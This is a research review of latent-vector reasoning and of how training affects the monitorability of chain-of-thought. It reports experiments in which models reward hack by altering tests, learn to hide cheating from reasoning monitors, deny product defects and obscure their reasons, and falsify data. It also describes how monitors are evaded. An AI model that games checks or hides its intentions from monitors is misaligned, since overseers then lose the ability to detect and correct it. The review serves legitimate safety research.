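LOTUS combines latent reasoning with loops. It puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six groups of 25, with one group for each expected step. The whole model runs over these positions six times, and each position learns to predict the corresponding word of a written solution. On the 3-billion-parameter model, LOTUS came within 1.5 points of written reasoning and finished reasoning 2.5 times as fast, in 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare calculations, both methods scored about 68%, and LOTUS was 6.9 times as fast.

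This is the best evidence that vectors can replace text without a loss of accuracy. But the problems are short, and six steps are enough for 99% of them. LOTUS is fast because it replaces a long series of passes with six, and some hard problems need the long series. Even on school maths, accuracy depended heavily on the number of loops. A version trained with two loops got 14.6% right, and one trained with four got 52.6%. These results don't show what would happen on a problem for which a leading model writes thousands of tokens.

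LOTUS also finishes sooner because a chip can process its 150 positions at the same time, not because it does less computation. It processes those positions six times, or 900 position-passes, to replace a written solution of perhaps a few dozen tokens. Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. A company that already keeps its chips busy by serving many customers at once might save little money, or even spend more.

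Jiang and colleagues tested somewhat harder material, including graduate-level science questions. Their method beat the mode in which Qwen3 answers without reasoning first, by an average of 1.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.0 point for the 4-billion-parameter model. The averages include a large gain on GSM8K for the bigger model (88.5% against 75.1%) and losses in science and legal reasoning. They didn't compare their method with Qwen3's full written reasoning.

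One experiment compared latent and written reasoning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a strict limit on tokens. With 512 tokens, the latent method averaged 44.9% and written reasoning 37.9%. With 1,024 tokens, the averages were 48.6% and 47.7%. The latent method's lead shrank from 7 points to 0.9 when the model had more room to write, so written reasoning probably scored lower at 512 tokens mainly because it got cut off.

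In models with up to about 3 billion parameters, vectors can replace short written solutions. None of these studies tests whether they can replace long ones, which oversight depends on most.

### What a loop costs

A looped model stores fewer weights than an ordinary model of the same depth, but it doesn't need less computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) notes that looping a model *N* times multiplies its training computation by about *N*, so a fair test has to compare it with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Raschka adds that each loop normally has to store its own vectors for processing later tokens, so looping doesn't save that memory either.

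Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what a loop gives in return. They trained 116 models with the same depth but different numbers of loops, and fitted a formula for the size of ordinary model that would perform equally well:

effective size = weights used once + *r*^0.46 × weights in the loop

Here *r* is the number of loops. The exponent would be 1 if repeating a layer helped as much as adding a new one, and 0 if repeating it didn't help at all. At 0.46, running a group of layers four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 groups but takes the computation of four. In the paper's example, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops performs like an ordinary model of 580 million parameters but takes as much computation to train as one of 1 billion.

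They measured performance by how well the models predicted text. On maths and reasoning tests, where loops should help most, they found no consistent difference. The exponent also depends on the design. Passing information between loops through more than one channel raised it to 0.65. A common shortcut, which lets only the later loops learn directly from each error, lowered it to 0.38 but cut training computation per token by about 30%. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) studies how far to take this shortcut, since the computation it frees can be used to train on more data.

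*SMELT* (2026) reported a more favourable result with much larger models (up to 54 billion parameters). Running the middle half of the layers twice reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by 6.8% to 18.0%. The advantage was largest on code and grew with the length of the text.

The two results are compatible. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models had fewer weights than the ordinary models they competed with. SMELT uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, so its developers could add weights without adding much computation. They made the layers narrower to offset the computation added by the second loop, then added enough weights to restore the total. Looping therefore seems worthwhile for a developer who can replace the lost weights without much extra computation. A saving of up to 18% is a good reason to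 loop some layers twice, but far too small to suggest that loops could replace thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Why feedback makes training expensive

During pretraining, a standard transformer processes all the tokens of a document at once, so a 94-layer model needs only 94 rounds of computation, one per layer, for a document of 8,192 tokens. If each token's input includes the previous token's final vector, the model can't start on the second token until the first has been through all 94 layers, and the document needs 94 × 8,192 = 770,048 rounds. The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but chips designed to do many calculations at once would spend most of their time idle.

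Looped models avoid this problem because all tokens can go through each loop at the same time. Coconut and CODI mostly avoid it too, by starting from a pretrained model and adding only a handful of vectors. The problem becomes serious for a model that feeds a vector back at every token throughout training.

Wang and colleagues found a way around this problem. They run a document through the model, shift each final vector one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and run the whole document through again. Each extra pass allows one more round of feedback. They used one pass for 75% of the training batches, two for 22% and three for 3%. That averages 1.28 passes per batch, so feedback added about 28% to the computation.

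A second version, which averaged 1.5 passes, did well for the compute it used. This 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took as much compute as training an ordinary model on 600 billion. After further training to follow instructions, it scored 73.1% on GSM8K. An ordinary model scored 68.4% after 400 billion tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. The feedback model also beat the trillion-token model on competition maths, but did slightly worse on one of two coding tests. The feedback model had a small advantage in these comparisons because it received three passes per batch in the later training, while the ordinary models received one.

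So the penalty for feedback can be much smaller than one would expect from 770,048 rounds. But the shortcut may work only because the model makes little use of long hidden chains. The researchers took four maths solutions that the model had written with token-by-token feedback and reconstructed its internal state in three parallel passes, which led to the same next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes let a result return from the top of the network to the bottom only twice, so almost nothing the model did can have depended on a longer chain of feedback. A model that relied on long chains, and could replace long written reasoning with them, might need many more passes to train.

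### Whether reinforcement learning removes the penalty

Some commentators argue that the penalty will matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write its own attempts at each problem one token at a time, whatever its design. Feeding a vector back adds less than 1% to the computation for each token, so it would hardly slow the writing down. A developer who spent most of the budget on reinforcement learning would have less reason to prefer a design that suits pretraining.

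The argument holds for writing the attempts, but the model also has to learn from them. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affected the probability of every token in an attempt. A standard transformer can process the whole attempt at once, since the text already exists. A model with feedback also needs the vectors, and if its weights have changed since it wrote the attempt, it has to recompute them one after another.

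Wang and colleagues suggest either saving the vectors when the model writes the attempt or approximating them with a few parallel passes, but they haven't tried either in reinforcement learning. Saved vectors go out of date as the weights change. Using saved vectors also prevents the algorithm from learning that an early vector helped with a later token, which a model would need to learn to reason well in vectors.

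A made-up budget shows how much the total computation depends on this step. Suppose that pretraining takes 90 units of computation, writing attempts takes 7 and learning from them takes 3. If feedback multiplies pretraining computation by 1.28 and learning from attempts takes three passes, the total rises from 100 to about 131. If reinforcement learning grows until the three parts are 50, 35 and 15, the same multipliers raise the total to 144. The penalty shrinks with this growth only if learning from attempts takes little extra computation. With saved vectors and a single pass, the total would be 125 in the first case and 114 in the second.

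Reinforcement learning also needs variety, because it compares different attempts at the same problem. Picking tokens at random provides that variety. Coconut computes the same vectors from the same question every time, so its attempts can differ only in the written answer. This limits reinforcement learning but doesn't prevent it. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve latent vectors with the same limitation, and the average score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 41.3% to 48.4%.

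A design that keeps both tokens and vectors may be the easiest path away from written reasoning. A developer can pretrain an ordinary model, add vector feedback late, and still have a model that writes. Before further training, Wang and colleagues' model often wrote shorter solutions when feedback was on, which would make sense if the vectors were doing some of the reasoning. The effect weakened after the model was trained on worked solutions from ordinary models. Wang and colleagues suspect that training it on its own attempts would keep the solutions short. If so, reinforcement learning could gradually move reasoning out of the text without the model first getting worse.

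### Whether latent means unreadable

People can't read latent vectors directly, but a model already has a component that turns its final vectors into words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI, again with GPT-2 Small. They took the ten most likely tokens for each vector and searched them for a complete correct solution in which the numbers for each calculation appeared before its result. In one problem, the model had to find the total time needed to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens from Coconut's vectors included 30 for the crosswords, then 40 for the sudokus, then the total of 70.

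When the models had answered correctly, the search found a full solution 93% of the time for Coconut and 71% for CODI, counting numbers in the question as available. It found solutions to unrelated problems at most 7% of the time, so it wasn't just finding numbers by chance. CODI's vectors rarely repeated numbers from the question, and the search succeeded only 8% of the time for CODI when those numbers weren't counted.

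The method did worse where an overseer would need it most. When the models answered wrongly, it found a correct solution in only 36% of cases for Coconut and 24% for CODI. It also worked less well on longer problems. For Coconut, the success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, though only 13 problems were that long. More fundamentally, the researchers had to know the right solution before they could look for it, and someone checking whether a model is planning something unexpected would not know what to look for.

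A developer can also train vectors to be readable. In LOTUS, the most likely word at each position matched the written solution 70.9% of the time. In this case, the training that made the vectors readable also improved accuracy: the full method scored 70.0%, compared with 63.3% for a version that learned only from final answers. But the vectors were readable because they were trained to match written solutions, and they might not stay readable if later training rewarded only answers.

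In August 2026, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tested more directly whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, which is a different task from decoding a solution. The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model questions with and without a hint containing the right answer. A monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Because some of the models ignored hints, the researchers first trained them to follow hints at various rates.

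They compared written reasoning with CODI and SIM-CoT. Some monitors were language models that had learned from labelled examples to read the written reasoning, or the latent vectors decoded into words. Others were probes, which are small classifiers that look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers while it gives its answer. The score is the chance that a monitor ranks a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores on familiar data add back the drops that the researchers reported on new data:

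| What the monitor read | Maths, familiar data | Maths, new data | Common sense, familiar data | Common sense, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CODI's vectors as words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT's vectors as words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Probe, written-reasoning model | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Probe, CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
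| Probe, SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The type of reasoning made little difference on familiar maths problems, and the task mattered more. When a hint changed a maths answer, the final answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when the hint didn't change the answer. The corresponding figures for common-sense questions, where it is easier to argue plausibly for any answer, were 26% and 7%. To create a deliberate mismatch, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from random other questions, and the score for written common-sense reasoning rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

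SIM-CoT's closer supervision didn't make it easier to monitor. On the common-sense questions, its decoder produced almost the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector. Its probe's score also fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on new questions, which is barely better than guessing.

These results are reassuring about latent reasoning, but they cover only a small model and one simple behaviour that the researchers had trained into it. The probe worked well even on a model that did no reasoning, so a hint leaves evidence in the answer itself. A plan that unfolds over many steps may leave no similar evidence.

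The monitors for latent reasoning were also trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. Monitoring written reasoning takes less preparation. Qwen3-14B, a language model with no special training for the task, scored 0.87 on the new problems when given the written maths reasoning. Such a model can also detect misbehaviour that nobody thought to collect examples of, whereas a probe detects only the kind it was trained to find.

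## What training does to written reasoning that stays in use

Vectors have so far replaced only short written solutions, so models may keep writing out longer reasoning for some time. But training might make that reasoning less useful to an overseer by rewarding right answers, rewarding brevity, or penalizing certain content in the reasoning. Researchers have tested all three, and their results seem to conflict.

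### How to score monitorability

To find out whether a monitor is right, researchers need to know what the model really did and why. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* described three kinds of test that get at the truth without relying on the reasoning:

- An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms. If the model's answers shift, the change caused it, and the monitor has to find signs of this in the reasoning.
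- A process test uses maths and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of those routes in the reasoning.
- An outcome-property test relies on something that the result gives away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and correctly clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when cheating is rare. If a model cheats 1% of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0 × 1 = 0.

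Intervention tests have to adjust for the times a model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it caused at least 60/85 = 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags that share gets a full true-positive score. But if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the other 20%, the hint decided 80/85 = 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor can therefore score well on these tests and still miss some answers that the hint decided.

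The researchers found most leading models of the time fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar performance and better monitorability by using more compute. The true failures in the outcome tests came from tasks with broken tools or missing information, where a model could falsely claim to have finished without needing to reason about it. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made the reasoning of OpenAI's models look easier to read than it would be for other monitors.

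### Rewards for the right answer

*Monitoring Monitorability* also tracked early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, although Codex Max's fell considerably in the middle of training. It largely rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the models wrote. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale they had reached, but stressed that they had studied only two runs. They still expected training could in principle teach a model to compress its language.

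Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar early rise in two small open models, which they trained for 800 steps on maths, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. In the first 300 steps, the average score rose by as much as 0.17 with instruction-following, 0.11 with maths and 0.06 with science. In the remaining 500, it fell by 0.04 with maths, didn't change with science, and rose another 0.09 with the full mixture. This comparison slightly overstates the early gains because Xiong and colleagues used the best score from the first 300 steps, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

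Models that got better at their tasks didn't reliably become more monitorable. Xiong and colleagues linked the gains in monitorability to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that answers depended more on the reasoning. Most of their tests put a hint in the prompt, and a model that pays more attention to the prompt is probably more likely to mention the hint. Such gains might not help a monitor catch a plan that has no obvious trigger in the prompt.

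Outcome rewards can make written reasoning harder to monitor when they reward the wrong thing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* trained three open models on deliberately faulty rewards. One favoured answers that exceeded the prompt's word limit, another favoured responses by Google's Gemini over equally good ones by Claude, and a third favoured code that passed some tests but not all. On average, the models did what the faulty reward favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. Nobody graded the reasoning, yet a monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed the faulty reward. The models mostly kept reasoning about the task as stated.

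An earlier OpenAI experiment had the opposite result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) rewarded a coding agent for passing tests that it could alter, although its instructions forbade altering them. The agent cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote openly about it in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a monitor given only the reasoning caught almost every case.

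The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of cheating need different amounts of thought. To tamper with tests, an agent has to find the right ones and work out how to change them, and it does much of that work in its written reasoning. Writing too many words takes no planning, so a model can learn to do it without ever reasoning about it. This explanation remains a guess, because the experiments also used different models and monitors. If it is right, outcome rewards endanger monitoring mainly when the misbehaviour is simple.

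### Drift into unreadable text

Outcome rewards could also change the language itself. An evaluation of GPT-5 found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the middle of coding work, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that training on outcomes alone places no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, because any text that leads to the right answer earns the same reward. Training a model to imitate worked examples does set a limit, since the model does worse as it departs from the examples.

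They also proved that a developer who limits this drift limits the reward a model can reach. That sounds like a proof that readability and performance conflict, but it depends on how they define drift. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that people and the model give to each possible combination of reasoning and answer:

drift = sum of *P*(human) × ln(*P*(human) / *P*(model))

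Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and give one particular wrong answer the other 10%. If a model gives that wrong answer once in a million attempts, its answers alone produce a drift of about 1.1, even if every word it writes is plain English. At once in a trillion attempts, the drift is 2.4, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning on a task people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would have changed what the words meant. That is true, but a model could also write better reasoning in ordinary English, so the theorem doesn't show that developers have to give up readable text to get better answers. DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero is more relevant evidence of a trade-off,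 because performance suffered when the company discouraged mixed languages to make the reasoning more readable.

To see when drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths in two ways, by outcome rewards and by imitation. They then gave other small models part of the resulting reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from outcome training was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new.

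Sullivan and Koller infer that drift happens when training pushes a model into unfamiliar tasks. Three small models are weak evidence for this, but the result would matter if it held more widely, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models things they can't yet do. Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so a model trained on the same data may not be any better at interpreting the text.

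Unreadable text may still be useful to the model that writes it. Sullivan and Koller describe an experiment in which performance dropped considerably after researchers removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning.

### Pressure to be brief

Developers often reward models for using fewer tokens. A length penalty treats every token alike, although a task needs some much more than others. In the problem about Herman's birds, later steps start from the line "31 + 31 + 28 = 90 days", so a model that drops it will probably get the wrong answer. But suppose a model picks option A because the prompt mentions that most doctors would. The model can act on this hint without repeating it, because the hint is already in the prompt. Admitting the influence helps only the monitor, and the model can save tokens by leaving the admission out.

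Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three forms of this pressure on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One method cuts off each response at a fixed length, so it puts no pressure on responses that are already short. Another puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it. The last compares correct responses to the same problem and adds a bonus in proportion to

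0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If a model writes correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their rewards for length are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The model can always gain by writing a shorter response than its other attempts, however short those already are.

The researchers then tested whether a monitor could tell when something in the prompt had swayed the model. In one set of tests, the prompt revealed what the user would like to hear. No model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08, although some reasoning became about 70% shorter. Even the shortest reasoning usually began by summarizing the user's views.

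In the other set, a medical question included a claim that most doctors or colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. With the tightest target, 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B's dropping from 0.87 to 0.62. Some models stopped mentioning the claim, while others mentioned it only as support for a conclusion they presented as their own.

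The size of the drop depended on how far training had compressed the reasoning, not on how many tokens were left. At the tightest target, Olmo3-7B still wrote more than Qwen3-8B under the fixed cutoff, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen scored 0.83. Keeping shortened reasoning above some minimum length is therefore not enough to make it safe, and a better warning sign is how far the model's reasoning has moved from its original form.

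Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning helped other models predict what a model would do in a similar case. The measure is the share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The measure is the share of the gap to 100% accuracy that reading the reasoning closes, so a rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. It fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic levels, but also in about half of attempts for patients with prediabetic levels. It still cited glucose as the main factor, and the measure fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

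Brevity doesn't always have this effect. One method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and slightly improved the measure. Much of a model's reasoning may be padding that neither the model nor its overseer needs. But all these tests used single questions, and a long task gives a model many more opportunities to leave out something important.

### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Baker and colleagues trained their coding agent to pass the tests and penalised it when a monitor caught it planning to cheat. Early in training, it wrote more genuine solutions than an agent trained only on test results, and cheated no more often. Later it learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning. It still cheated less than the agent trained only on test results, but the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating.

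In ordinary training, a developer cannot tell from the monitor alone when the penalty has stopped helping, because the alarms can stop whether the model has become honest or has learned to hide its intentions. Baker and colleagues could see when this change happened only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating independently. They recommended not putting optimization pressure directly on the reasoning, even if the resulting model performs slightly worse or costs more to run.

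Losing readable reasoning would weaken oversight considerably. During an actual training run of a leading model, the same researchers tested GPT-4o as a monitor for two widespread forms of cheating. Although GPT-4o was weaker than the model it was watching, it caught 95% of cases with access to the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

The cheating in the penalty experiment was simple, and the monitor could not see the agent's actions. A plan that takes many steps to work out should be harder to hide. A test in *Monitoring Monitorability* also suggests that penalising a few topics may not reduce monitorability broadly. OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning three topics, including cheating, and monitorability fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations. The penalised topics rarely came up in training, which probably limited the effect. When OpenAI instead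 rewarded a model for making its reasoning generally uninformative, monitorability fell sharply across the evaluations, at first largely because the model wrote much less.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally put some pressure on its models' reasoning. AI graders that scored the work of several released models could see the models' reasoning during parts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and checked its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

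OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. Its author judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

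The remaining concern is about effects too rare to change an average. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the 1.5% of attempts that are affected, and the grader marks it down each time. This would happen in 15 of every million attempts. (The review gives 150, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal, while barely changing the monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

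OpenAI also pointed to experiments in which the reasoning didn't change much under pressure. All but one of these experiments applied that pressure to more attempts than the training of any released model had. They are good evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but a habit of occasionally admitting to bad motives might disappear much faster.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. For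 the older Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 returned to the subject, and a heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes the reasoning as having been exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

Redwood Research argued that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 of them contain no fault is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. For the smaller error that chance is about 99%, so the same check would probably have missed it. Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the mistake too. A policy of leaving the reasoning alone is evidently hard to carry out when many teams build training tasks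 in parallel.

Other parts of training may do more harm to written reasoning than accidental grading does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects this is largely because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers also shapes the reasoning. Developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on any bad habits the old ones learned.

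### Why the results differ

In one proposed account, the reward has two parts, one that depends on the model's output and one that depends on the text of its reasoning, and the effect of training depends on whether honest reasoning can earn both. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing its reasoning in capital letters. The model can still write in capitals that it is going to cheat, so the requirement does no harm. A reward for logically sound steps may even help, because reasoning that satisfies it also leads to better answers. The danger comes when the output that earns the most reward depends on reasoning that the second part penalises, because the model can then earn both only if its text stops describing what it is doing.

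The researchers who proposed this account tested it by training models to track coin flips and to insert flaws into code, with various rewards for the reasoning. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy, which may be why some earlier attempts to make models hide their reasoning failed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the account also predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and results on toy tasks matched this prediction.

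This account fits the results of Baker and colleagues' penalty well, including the early improvement. When the agent can solve a task honestly, a genuine solution satisfies both the tests and the monitor. The two rewards conflict only on harder tasks, where the agent has to cheat to pass. This case was already known when the researchers devised the account, so it is not an independent test.

Length penalties fit this account less neatly. A generous limit leaves room for both the steps of the task and the reasons behind the answer, but a very tight one may not. That would explain why only the tightest target badly damaged monitoring of the medical questions. But the account doesn't let a developer predict how tight a limit is too tight, and it doesn't explain why the same target did so little harm when the prompt revealed the user's views. Perhaps models need some written reasoning to work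 out what a user wants to hear, but can copy an answer suggested by colleagues without any.

If the account is right, the accidental grading should have done little harm as long as the reasoning rarely contained anything that would lower the grade. OpenAI's averages are consistent with that. But the grading should have done harm in the rare cases that worry Redwood Research, and the averages can't rule that out.

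Faulty outcome rewards are the hardest case for the account. They put no reward on the reasoning, so the output reward had nothing to conflict with, yet monitorability was still very low. A fair defense is that the account covers only reasoning the model needs for the task, and a model needs none to write too many words. The account also explains little about gradual drift in language, which requires only that nothing rewards plain English. It is therefore useful for checking a proposed reward for obvious problems, but a reward that passes may still leave a monitor with little to read.

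### Restoring what training removed

Developers can also train models to be more monitorable. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a method that directly rewards a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. The researchers plant an influence in the prompt, and a language model judges the answer and the reasoning separately. The trained model gets 4 points if it follows the influence and admits this in its reasoning, loses 2 if it does only one of these, and gets 0 if it does neither. Because the model scores higher by following the influence openly than by resisting it, a developer would have to check that the training didn't also make the model easier to sway.

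*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a remedy for faulty rewards that developers can use without knowing what the fault is. A language model generates a guess about what the reward favours from a range of the trained model's attempts and their rewards. The developer adds this guess to the prompt during training, and the trained model learns to reason about it openly. Monitorability rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure.

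Bakker and Anwar wanted a method that would also work for misbehaviour that nobody had thought of, and that wouldn't give the model a particular monitor to fool. They reward mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning helps to predict the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. The method then compares how probable each output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all the attempts:

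reward = ln(probability after its own reasoning / average probability) / length of output

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.25) = 1.16. If the reasoning in all four attempts were so vague that the output was equally likely after each, the reward would be ln 1 = 0.

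A model could cheat by inventing a private code, with one meaningless phrase for each output. To discourage this, Bakker and Anwar penalise the model when the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning change. The method also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of attempts, so training concentrates on the rest.

Researchers tested the new training method on three models with damaged reasoning. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write less. Another model rated its reasoning for completeness and clarity, and its score on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on a test of general knowledge and 24% on competition maths. The paper's summary claims that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which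 overstates the general knowledge and maths results. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well on this model.

The second model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to pass coding tests dishonestly without alerting a monitor. The third, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, worked as a customer-service agent. It had learned to deny product defects and to obscure its reasons after training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of being shut down. Here the method clearly did better than rewarding length (all figures are percentages):

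| | Before | After the new training | After rewarding length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheated | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Coding: other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Customer service: defects denied | 55.6 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| Customer service: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5 | 93.1 | 38.8 |

Rewarding length produced fewer denials than the new method, but mainly because the customer-service model refused to answer 67% of the time.

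The share of programs with cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less, not because the monitor caught more. Bakker and Anwar found that the coding model had mostly switched to reasoning that it could already turn into correct code. This is welcome, but it is different from getting a dishonest model to reveal its plans. The monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating.

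The method worked on undamaged models too. On three safety benchmarks, monitors got better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a response would be harmful, even though the reasoning became slightly shorter. Bakker and Anwar found no meaningful increase in the compressed model's CoT controllability, which is its ability to alter its reasoning on request.

The customer-service model improved this much after 700 training steps, so the damage was much easier to repair than the loss of a complex trait under Dollo's law. But the researchers had also caused the damage with fairly short training, and the models had probably kept most of their older habits. A leading model might go through far more reinforcement learning before anyone tried to repair its reasoning. Bakker and Anwar have not yet shown whether the gains would last through further training, or hold up in a model that was actively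 trying to avoid detection. Their method also rewards reasoning for being informative rather than readable, so it might do little for a model whose language had drifted.

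## GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability during 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or deliberately flawed training. The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was the first large test of the loss argument on a widely deployed model. If optimization favours more efficient substitutes for written reasoning, a much more capable model should write down less of its reasoning, and monitors that read the text should catch less. Both happened with Astra, but people disagree about the cause.

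### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did better on tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found a bigger difference in a simulated research project where the model could falsify data. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

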